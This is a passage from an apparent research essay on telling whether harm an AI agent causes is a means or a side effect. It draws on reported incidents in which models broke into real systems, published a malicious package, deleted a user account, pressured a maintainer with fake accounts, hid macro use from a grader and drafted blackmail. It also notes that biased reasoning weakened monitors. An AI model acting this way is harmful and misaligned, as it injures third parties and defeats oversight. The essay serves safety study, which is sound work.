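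Here the written reasoning and the activity both link the misleading margin to avoiding suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case in which Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had not written that reason. The researchers did not report changing the represented link in either case to see whether the deception stopped.

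### Disapproval that does not stop an action

If a network represents an action as wrong and performs it anyway, different circuits (sets of connections that work together) may produce the representation and the action. One circuit might drive the search for credentials while another represents the search as unsafe. The second circuit could be too weak to stop the first, or it could have no connection to the choice of action.

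Anthropic tested this by changing the strength of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in the credential case. Strengthening it made the model more likely to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. This representation of danger could therefore affect the model's action, but at its normal strength it had not prevented the search. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered looking in the program's memory and instead pursued the task by ordinary means.

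Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative association with it. In some other cases, strengthening the feature moderately made the bad action more common, and the model refused only when the feature was strengthened further. A researcher who tested only one strength could wrongly conclude that the feature only encourages the action or only prevents it.

A representation of disapproval is good evidence of knowledge, so it helps show whether there was oblique intent and whether the model was misaligned or mistaken. It doesn't show whether the loss was a means, because an agent can knowingly go against the user's wishes in both case A and case B. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to examine the circuit that drove the command. If that circuit used the loss to make room, the loss was a means, even though another part of the network represented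 it as a reason to stop.

### What a complete test would require

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, and towards work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Another is that a growing number of investigations depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports progress in translating network activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

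None of these studies meets all three conditions in a case of harm. The Sokoban studies come closest to meeting them for ordinary steps towards a goal, and the experiment with even numbers changed what the model represented as a consequence of an answer. The Mythos Preview cases involve real damage and deception, but the interventions changed the model's mood, caution or sense of risk, not its representation of what the harm would achieve.

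In the backup example, an experimenter could pause the agent in case A just before it runs the command and replace the activity that represents the backups as filling the disk with activity from a run in which the backups are on another disk. The agent's input text would stay the same. If the agent now left the backups alone and looked for something else to delete, the third condition would be met. The same replacement in case B should make no difference. If the agent in case A still deleted the backups, the experimenter would have to check that the replacement had worked, perhaps by asking the agent where the backups were. Arghal and colleagues found that a change in one layer can leave behaviour unchanged even where a probe reads the information well.

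## Four security incidents examined by several methods

Questioning a model, editing its surroundings and reading its internal activity each give a partial answer about why it acted. Anthropic's researchers used all three to study a set of incidents they found in 2026, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had in fact given the models internet access, and they ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

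Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with almost the same name. In the worst of four such runs, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
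- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to enter a third party's machine.

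Anthropic has given the Opus 4.6 incident only a preliminary assessment, so most of the evidence concerns the other three models.

### Anthropic's July explanation and its reversal

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". According to the report, the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise because the prompt had told them there was no internet. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock correctly gave the year as 2026.

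In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. Claude's statements about its beliefs, like the reasons it gives, may be inaccurate, and Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that tend to justify the model's actions. Recklessness means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Unlike recklessness in criminal law, it doesn't require the agent to have recognised the risk. Neither term distinguishes harm used as a means from harm as a side effect, because a model can be reckless about both.

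Anthropic was investigating its own models, so it also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement has a first term of eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as Anthropic's own staff do. This investigation is separate from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was published on 20 October and relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

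### What Claude Mythos 5 took to be real

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions (three in total). It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of actions and did not address the question after 27%.

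The comparison shows that the model could recognise most of the evidence, but it probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the separate instances the question directly, without a prompt telling them that there was no internet. Even a fair-minded reader of that prompt would at first have leaned towards thinking it was a simulation.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. The rate also depended on the expected reader. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the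 researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%.

To test whether these statements affected the model's actions, Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing and changed a tool output so that the internet looked more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share with out-of-scope actions stayed near 45%. Making the internet look fake didn't change that share much either.

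A direct statement had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line saying the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

In another set of replays, near points where the model had taken harmful actions, a user message reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the message had appeared:

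| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been taking it. The researchers saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

Finally, they used natural language autoencoders to describe the network's activity during 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Autoencoders can invent details, and Anthropic considers this result inconclusive on its own. If the descriptions are accurate, they are evidence about what the model foresaw, but not about the purpose of the attack.

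### How Opus 4.7 and the research model differed

By contrast, when Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, reasoning that the company was reachable from the exercise's network and had the target's name.

Replays confirmed that the model's behavior depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real. In unedited replays, the model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at 67%. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

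The model could also work out that it lacked permission. When the researchers asked who had authorised its actions and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the actions were not permitted. Yet its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, so its fault was mostly that it didn't raise the question itself.

The research model reasoned at length about whether the internet was real. It ran tests, found evidence on both sides and concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of this evidence as real, while separate instances classed 66% as real. In replays of the same period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

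In July, Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, because it was the newest of the three. That decision looks lucky in light of the replays. When they started from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when the company name was fictitious, but always did when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Real evidence could therefore change the model's behaviour, but usually only if the model explicitly concluded that the situation was real.

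### Which of the harms were means

Anthropic examines what the models believed and how cautious they were, but doesn't sort the harms into means and side effects. Most of its edits can't separate the two, because they change whether an action would hurt real people or break a rule, and a harmful step can be equally useful for finding the flag in every version.

The record of Mythos 5's actions is more helpful. A document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional company would install a certain package if it existed. Publishing a package under that name was a way to run code on the target and so reach the flag. The model spent most of its run trying to open the accounts it needed, changed its approach when one failed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Publishing the package was therefore a means, since an agent behaves this way when it intends a step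 in Bratman's sense. In some replays, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package, which is further evidence because it was seeking another route to the same result.

The 15 outside installations were a side effect rather than a means. The plan needed only the target to install the package and would have worked just as well if nobody else had. By Ward and colleagues' test, guaranteeing the outside installations would have given the model no reason to stop, because it would still have lacked access to the target. The model had partly foreseen this side effect when it wrote that publishing on the real internet would be an attack.

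This case still raises the closeness problem. Publishing malicious code on a public registry is the same event as exposing the public to it, so the exposure was a means. The installations were further events, like the deaths of the passengers on the insured plane.

Using the leaked credentials was a new choice, so it requires a separate verdict. The security company's machine had already installed the package, and the model could have left the credentials alone. It had taken the outside scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. If it also expected the database to bring it closer to the flag, entering the database was a means under Ward and colleagues' definition, which uses the agent's own model of the situation. This holds even though the database had nothing to do with the flag.

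The evidence for this verdict is weaker than for the one on publishing, because a model with a habit of trying any credentials it finds would have done the same. An experimenter could replay the moment with a note that the database belongs to the exercise but holds nothing that helps find the flag. A model that was using the database to get the flag should then leave it alone.

For Opus 4.7, the flag was a user's name, so reading the company's user records was clearly a means of finding it. Deleting an account is harder to classify, since it doesn't obviously help find a name, and Anthropic doesn't say what it was for.

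The research model attacked its neighbours because it suspected that one of them held the flag. In one set of replays, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that the model attacked other systems as a means of finishing its task, and that it didn't value the flag enough to keep searching once it had an acceptable way to stop. The Opus 4.6 version's eight attempts to give up also suggest this.

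### Indifference, motivated belief and momentum

Indifference to harming real people explains only part of Mythos 5's behavior. If the model had been indifferent, signs that its environment was real should have changed what it wrote but not what it did. The replays at the decision to publish fit this well, as do five passages in which the model noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though none of those steps was harmful. But the model gave up its original route when it was told in a single line that the host was live, which an indifferent model would not have done.

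Motivated belief explains why the statement had to be so plain. On this view, the model continues as long as it can still reason that it may be in a simulation, which is possible after a realistic certificate but not after a flat statement. Anthropic later ran Mythos 5 through simulated exercises, and it took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, it reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. Because these exercises were in fact simulated, they are weaker evidence of bias than the incident.

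The assumption that a task is only a simulation may have started as a reasonable habit, since many training tasks use mock websites, where it is correct. In certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. The decline suggests that training did not consistently reward the excuse, though it had not eliminated it.

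Anthropic had also trained the final Mythos 5 without some tasks that taught models to accept failure when a task was impossible. It now considers this a mistake. A version with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model scored 4.1.

Unlike indifference and motivated belief, momentum explains why a clear reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns. But the model may simply give less weight to older instructions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting three turns of unrelated work between the reminder and the next harmful step. Momentum can't explain how the attack began, however, because Mythos 5 had done little harm when it decided to publish.

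Most plausibly, then, the model chose the attack to get the flag, accepted poor reasons for thinking nobody would be hurt, and became harder to stop as it went on. The poor reasons also made monitoring less effective. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

### The UK AISI incident

A similar incident occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, but the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The July explanation, that a false statement about the internet misled the models, therefore doesn't apply. The institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the 17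 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues found stronger evidence of motivated belief than the comparison between 1% and 79%. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured a simulation, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have favoured a real maintainer. For instance, Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers use such assistants.

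As the attack went on, the model also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the new evidence in 25 runs and judged that in 18 of them the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

Some evidence also supports indifference. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reasons in its chain of thought were practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5's main reasons were harm or the limits of the task.

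One of the edits in the replays comes close to testing whether the harm was a means. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed, mostly to make clear that the maintainer was a real outsider. They also added that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not reach the flag. An agent that accepted this and was attacking only to get the flag would have stopped. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

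That looks like momentum, but the model may not have accepted the correction. When the researchers questioned it during these runs, it said increasingly often that attacking the maintainer would help with its task. If those answers were sincere, the model still saw the attack as a means to completing the task. The summary also still listed steps of the attack as things to do next, and the model may have followed that list as a plan. A cleaner experiment would remove those steps, change only whether the attack could reach the flag, and count only the runs in which the model, when asked, agreed that the attack could not.

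## Persona or underlying model

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while writing that the maintainer was simulated. A language model's text usually expresses a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant that users know as Claude or ChatGPT. That character may have a purpose that the network producing the text lacks.

### How a text predictor produces characters

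People write with beliefs and aims, so a network that predicts the next word of a document does better if it can infer what the writer believes and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author but did not state the author's type.

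Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, written by types of author with different beliefs. A linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activity halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole held neither set of beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another, but it could write as an author who held one of them. Similarly, a network that continues a murder story may represent what the murderer wants, and use this to predict the murderer's next move, without having that aim itself.

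*Simulators* (janus, 2022) applied this idea to language models in general. As *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) summarises it, a model simulates worlds made of text, and a helpful assistant appears when the text so far looks like a conversation with one. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing roles, which lets people discuss apparent deception without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan later noted that a model may play a distribution of characters at once. If the migration agent has written only a delete command, the text so far could belong to a character who wants space or one who is tidying up, and the model may be playing both.

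Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the network behind an AI assistant learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. If the user requested the flaws, the same code suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. This would explain why inoculation prompting works.

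### The villain's purpose and the author's

Suppose a novelist writes about a villain who poisons a rival to inherit a fortune. The poisoning is the villain's means to the inheritance, but for the novelist it is part of the plot and perhaps a means of creating suspense.

Ward and colleagues' test gives different results for the villain and the novelist. If the rival were certain to die of a fever, the villain would have no reason to use the poison, but the novelist might still want a murder and choose another victim. If the publisher asked for a comedy, the novelist would drop the poisoning, though the villain would have as much reason for it as before. A network that only predicts text may differ from both, writing the poisoning because it is a likely continuation, with no further aim for the story.

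The analogy to fiction fails when the text has effects outside the story. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) applies the idea of make-believe to chatbots. This is reasonable for a chatbot's statements, which a reader can treat as fiction, but a computer executes a delete command whether or not a character wrote it. The company therefore loses its backups whether the purpose belongs to the persona or to the underlying model.

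If a novelist knew that every poisoning they wrote would really happen, they could not excuse a death by saying that only the villain wanted the money, because they would have foreseen the death as virtually certain. A similar claim about a network would require evidence that it distinguishes text that will only be read from text that a scaffold will run.

### Aims learned by acting

Reward training may give a network aims of its own, since it seems to meet Butlin's condition that learning be sensitive to an output's later benefits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. Such a network pursues wins without any human characters to draw on. Reward training could build similar machinery in a language model, which might then use the Assistant as a mask.

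Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect otherwise. First, later training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has. Second, the network can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adapting one of those simulations is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They also observe few signs that trained models have goals outside conversations. For example, when a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and continued the file.

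One notable exception came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. Although Claude was completing the user's words rather than its own, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same network before its later training usually gave each outcome about 50%.

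Marks and colleagues think the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text the network writes. They also expect that much more reward training could make the persona account less complete. In their informal observation, they did not notice the account predicting behaviour less well as such training grew in 2025. The account seems more reliable for ordinary conversation than for agents trained at length with rewards for completing tasks.

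### What a user is addressing

An operator who asks an agent why it deleted a folder might be addressing the model, the hardware running it, or something else. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the operator is addressing a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The weights are only numbers until a computer runs them, and one conversation can move between machines or even models. He uses "thread" to mean the series of processing steps that inherit the same conversation history.

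Chalmers describes this entity as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as desiring it, whether or not it has a mind. By this standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the floor. Like Dennett's intentional stance, these terms let an investigator ask what a deletion was for.

Identifying the thread doesn't show that its explanation is accurate. By Chalmers's definition, a new instance that receives the whole conversation as its history continues the same thread, even though it didn't compute the delete command. The new instance would have the text of the conversation but might lack the internal activity that led to the command.

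A thread can also contain more than one character. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that a single prompt can turn an assistant into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs. The conversation history continues through the change, so to determine what a command was for, an investigator needs to know which character was active when the model wrote it.

### A character that training can strengthen

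Some of the best evidence for the persona account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in o3-mini after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The trained model sometimes adopted a different persona in its chain of thought, such as a "bad boy".

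Each reward is a single number, and the grader gave rewards for wrong answers in one subject, not for malice in others. Since this training still produced broad misalignment, Wang and colleagues suggest that such misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. This weakens the argument that aims learned through reward must be separate from any persona.

OpenAI researchers searched inside GPT-4o for features that became more active after training on bad data. One was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening it almost completely removed the misalignment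 in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal information. Further training on 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model to 0% misalignment.

Strengthening a good persona can also reduce misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that is less active in the misaligned models. Steering with this feature brought their misalignment below 1%.

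These interventions show that representations of characters help cause the harmful answers, but not whether the harm is a means or an end. Suggesting a bank robbery did not help the model earn reward for bad car advice, so it was probably not a means to that reward. A malicious character might suggest a robbery for the sake of the harm, while a greedy character might suggest it as a means to money. Weakening a feature shared by both characters would reduce such suggestions in either case.

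The character is also not uniform. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies between questions, and that the original model's activity on a question could predict how aligned its answer would be after the narrow training. That fits the idea that training selects from what is already in the network, but it might select a set of separate tendencies rather than a single character. Wang and colleagues' test of reward hacking on real coding tasks produced no broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight, which fits the simple picture of a general villain less well. Either a character who cheats or a network that had learned to protect its reward might behave that way.

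### Gemini and the puzzle

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaves badly, apparently because it interprets a scenario as calling for bad behavior. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of tests. One set contained 40 workplace tasks that conflict with ethics, such as completing patient records when some data are missing. In another, Gemini had to guess a number using unreliable hints. The third was a version of the blackmail experiment.

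When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the scenario as contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation in which it should play along. In the number game, it often looked up the answer even though the prompt told it not to cheat and allowed it to give up.

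Sometimes Gemini recognised a safety test and took the tested action anyway. In one run, it drafted a blackmail email, called the prompt "a clear AI safety sandbox", judged that the email fitted the scenario perfectly and sent it. The AI character in the scenario threatens the executive as a means of avoiding deletion. But if Gemini is treating the scenario as a puzzle, the threat is a means of solving it, and the character's survival matters only because the puzzle seems to require it.

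An experimenter could separate these purposes by telling Gemini that the puzzle already counts as solved, while leaving the character in danger of deletion. This would remove the reason for the threat if its only purpose was to solve the puzzle, but not if the model was acting out the character's wish to survive. The new message might also make the scenario look more artificial, so the experimenter would need a comparison message that also made it look more artificial but didn't say the puzzle was solved.

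Google DeepMind reports no direct causal evidence that seeing a scenario as a puzzle makes Gemini behave worse. Another language model sorted the runs by reading Gemini's reasoning, and what Gemini wrote about the scenario may not have driven its actions. Even if the puzzle explanation is right, the model isn't necessarily safe, because a real task can also look like a puzzle.

### Changing the persona

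A more general test would change only the persona. In the backup example, the system prompt could describe the agent as a ruthless contractor, a cautious archivist or the usual assistant, while the operator's request, the disk, the tools and the agent's permissions stayed the same. If the agent deletes the backups under only one description, the pattern belongs to that persona, but if it does so under every description, the pattern is better attributed to the model.

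That would locate the deletion but not its purpose, because a reflex could persist across personas as well. The experimenter should therefore run each persona again with the backups on another disk. The results might look like this invented example:

| Persona | Deletes backups that fill the disk | Deletes backups on another disk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | 60% | 5% |
| Ruthless contractor | 90% | 5% |
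| Cautious archivist | 10% | 5% |

The assistant and the contractor both delete far more often when deleting makes room, which is evidence that the loss is a means for both. The archivist's difference is small enough that it might be chance. The most sensible reading is that the model can use the deletion as a means under more than one persona, and that the persona affects how much weight it gives to the backups. Attributing the behavior to only the persona or only the model would leave out part of this explanation.

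Changing the persona can easily change the task accidentally. An agent told "You are a cautious archivist" may preserve files because it reads the description as an instruction, not because it is expressing a different character. Descriptions that differ in manner or background, without mentioning caution or data, would make this confusion less likely. The rest of the prompt matters too. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro depending on the surrounding prompt, so the experimenter would need to try each persona in several prompts.

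A pattern that persists under every description might still belong to the usual assistant. In the coin-flip experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected words that Claude was writing for someone else, so a new name and job title may not remove the old character. Researchers could instead weaken a persona's features and leave the prompt unchanged. If the deletions continued and still depended on where the backups were, that would be better evidence of a purpose outside that persona. It would not be conclusive, because other features can support the same character. Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly affected misalignment, so the misalignment that remained in the model trained on bad legal advice could have come from another persona feature or from something that isn't a persona.

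A pattern that disappears can also be misleading. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that chooses whichever persona serves some goal. They imagine a network that simulates Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network could answer as Bob when asked about them and as Alice otherwise. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, but the user is still misled.

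A migration agent could avoid responsibility in the same way by switching to a careless persona whenever the disk is full. Testing each persona separately would reveal carelessness in one and no intention to lose the backups in any. To detect the switch, the experimenter would have to let the model choose its persona and vary whether losing the backups frees the space the migration needs. If the careless persona appears mainly when the loss would help, the choice of persona is serving the migration.

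## Plans spread across scaffolds, memory and subagents

A network that switches personas divides a job between characters. A scaffold can also divide a job, by giving each of several model instances a different prompt and a small part of the work. The plan may then be stored in files, ordinary code or messages between instances, and no single model call has to contain it.

### Where a scaffold can keep a purpose

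A language model is a "memory-less function", as van Duijn and colleagues put it, so the scaffold has to copy earlier text into each new input. If the migration agent writes "I need 200 GB" and runs a delete command ten calls later, the scaffold has copied that reason into the input from which the model generates the command.

Many scaffolds also keep a task list. The heading might be "Make room for the migration", with "Delete the five largest items" as a step below it. If those items are backups and the scaffold shows the model only the current step, the reason for deleting them appears in the list but not in the model's call.

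Notes let a project outlast any one session. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions. In the backup example, an agent might note on Monday that the migration needs 200 GB, and in a new session on Tuesday that the backups take up 210 GB. A line of scaffold code could then delete a folder bigger than the shortfall. The code would connect the two facts even though no model call had both in its context.

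When a history grows too long, the scaffold often has a model replace it with a summary. A summary such as "Next: delete the top five items in the ranked list" records the step but not its purpose. The next model call may then follow the step even when it is no longer useful, much like a cached habit. Unlike with a cached habit, restoring the full history would recover the reason for the step.

### A deletion divided among three instances

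An orchestrator is a model instance that splits up a job and writes instructions for other instances, called subagents. Suppose that in case A an orchestrator asks one subagent to list what uses disk space, another to rank the files by size and a third to delete the largest. The backups are the largest files, so the third subagent deletes them, and the migration finishes.

The deleting instance received a list and an order. Making room was no part of its task, so its prompt and reasoning can't settle whether the loss was a means. An investigator has to find what connected the deletion to free space:

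| Where the connection is stored | What happens if the migration gets a bigger disk just before the deletion |
|---|---|
| In the orchestrator's reasoning | The orchestrator can cancel the order |
| In the task list, after a summary has replaced the orchestrator's history | An instance that rereads the list can cancel the order |
| Nowhere | The deletion goes ahead |

The last version has no orchestrator. Suppose one engineer set up the listing instance to produce a weekly storage report, and another set up the ranking instance to sort new reports for people to read. A third engineer told the deleting instance to clear the top items from any sorted list in a shared folder, expecting only lists of duplicate files to appear there. Each instance does its job, the backups are deleted, and the migration happens to get the space it needs.

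Moving the backups to another disk would be a misleading test here, though it works well for a single agent. The listing instance reports only on the full disk, so the backups would drop off its list and survive, and the unplanned arrangement would look as if it had been deleting them to make room. Giving the migration a bigger disk avoids this problem because it removes the need for space without changing the list. The test also has to cover the whole system, since the deleting instance would follow its order in every version of the test.

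### Attributing the purpose to the whole

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that the whole system formed by a language model and its written memory and plans can have beliefs and desires. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each have a text file of goals, observations and plans. One resident, which started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what activities they would like. On this account, the best candidate for the resident's desire is a sentence in its file.

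The sentence counts as a desire because of what the program does with it, as *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) explains. "Delete the largest files" is an instruction if the scaffold passes it to the model as a task, and a prohibition if the scaffold uses it to block commands. So in the version with the task list, the loss of the backups can be a means for the whole agent, provided the list causes the deletion.

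In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design makes secret long-term plans easier to detect. The model's weights don't change between calls, so the model would have to store such a plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also expect an agent that knows what keys are for to collect only as many as it needs. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to collect useless keys are evidence against this.

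The argument about secrecy also has a gap, because copies of one model can arrive at the same plan independently without storing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents working on a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a pricing game, agents that could not communicate directly colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A harmful plan could likewise recur across calls even if the memory held only its results.

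Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a more general argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries, readily consults and trusts. They argued that the entry plays the same role as a memory and is one of Otto's beliefs. By that standard, a notes file that every session loads and follows is part of the agent, but an old log that no session opens is not.

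Critics of the extended mind object that relying on a tool doesn't make it part of your mind. The comparison with Otto is also imperfect, because he still exists when he puts his notebook down, whereas a model call ends with its output. But an investigator doesn't have to settle where the mind ends to ask whether the system would have deleted the backups if the note had been different.

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend purposes that belong to groups in *Group Agency* (2011). As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises List's definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Firms and courts can meet this definition. List and Pettit also show that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three instances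 vote on two questions, and the scaffold deletes the backups if a majority answers yes to each:

| | Does the migration need the space? | Are the backups safe to lose? | Would this instance delete them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team deletes the backups, although two of its three members would have kept them. It does so partly because it voted that the migration needs the space, and it would have kept them if that vote had gone the other way. The loss of the backups is therefore the team's means to the migration, and it makes little sense to look for a single instance that made the decision.

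### Harm that is nobody's means

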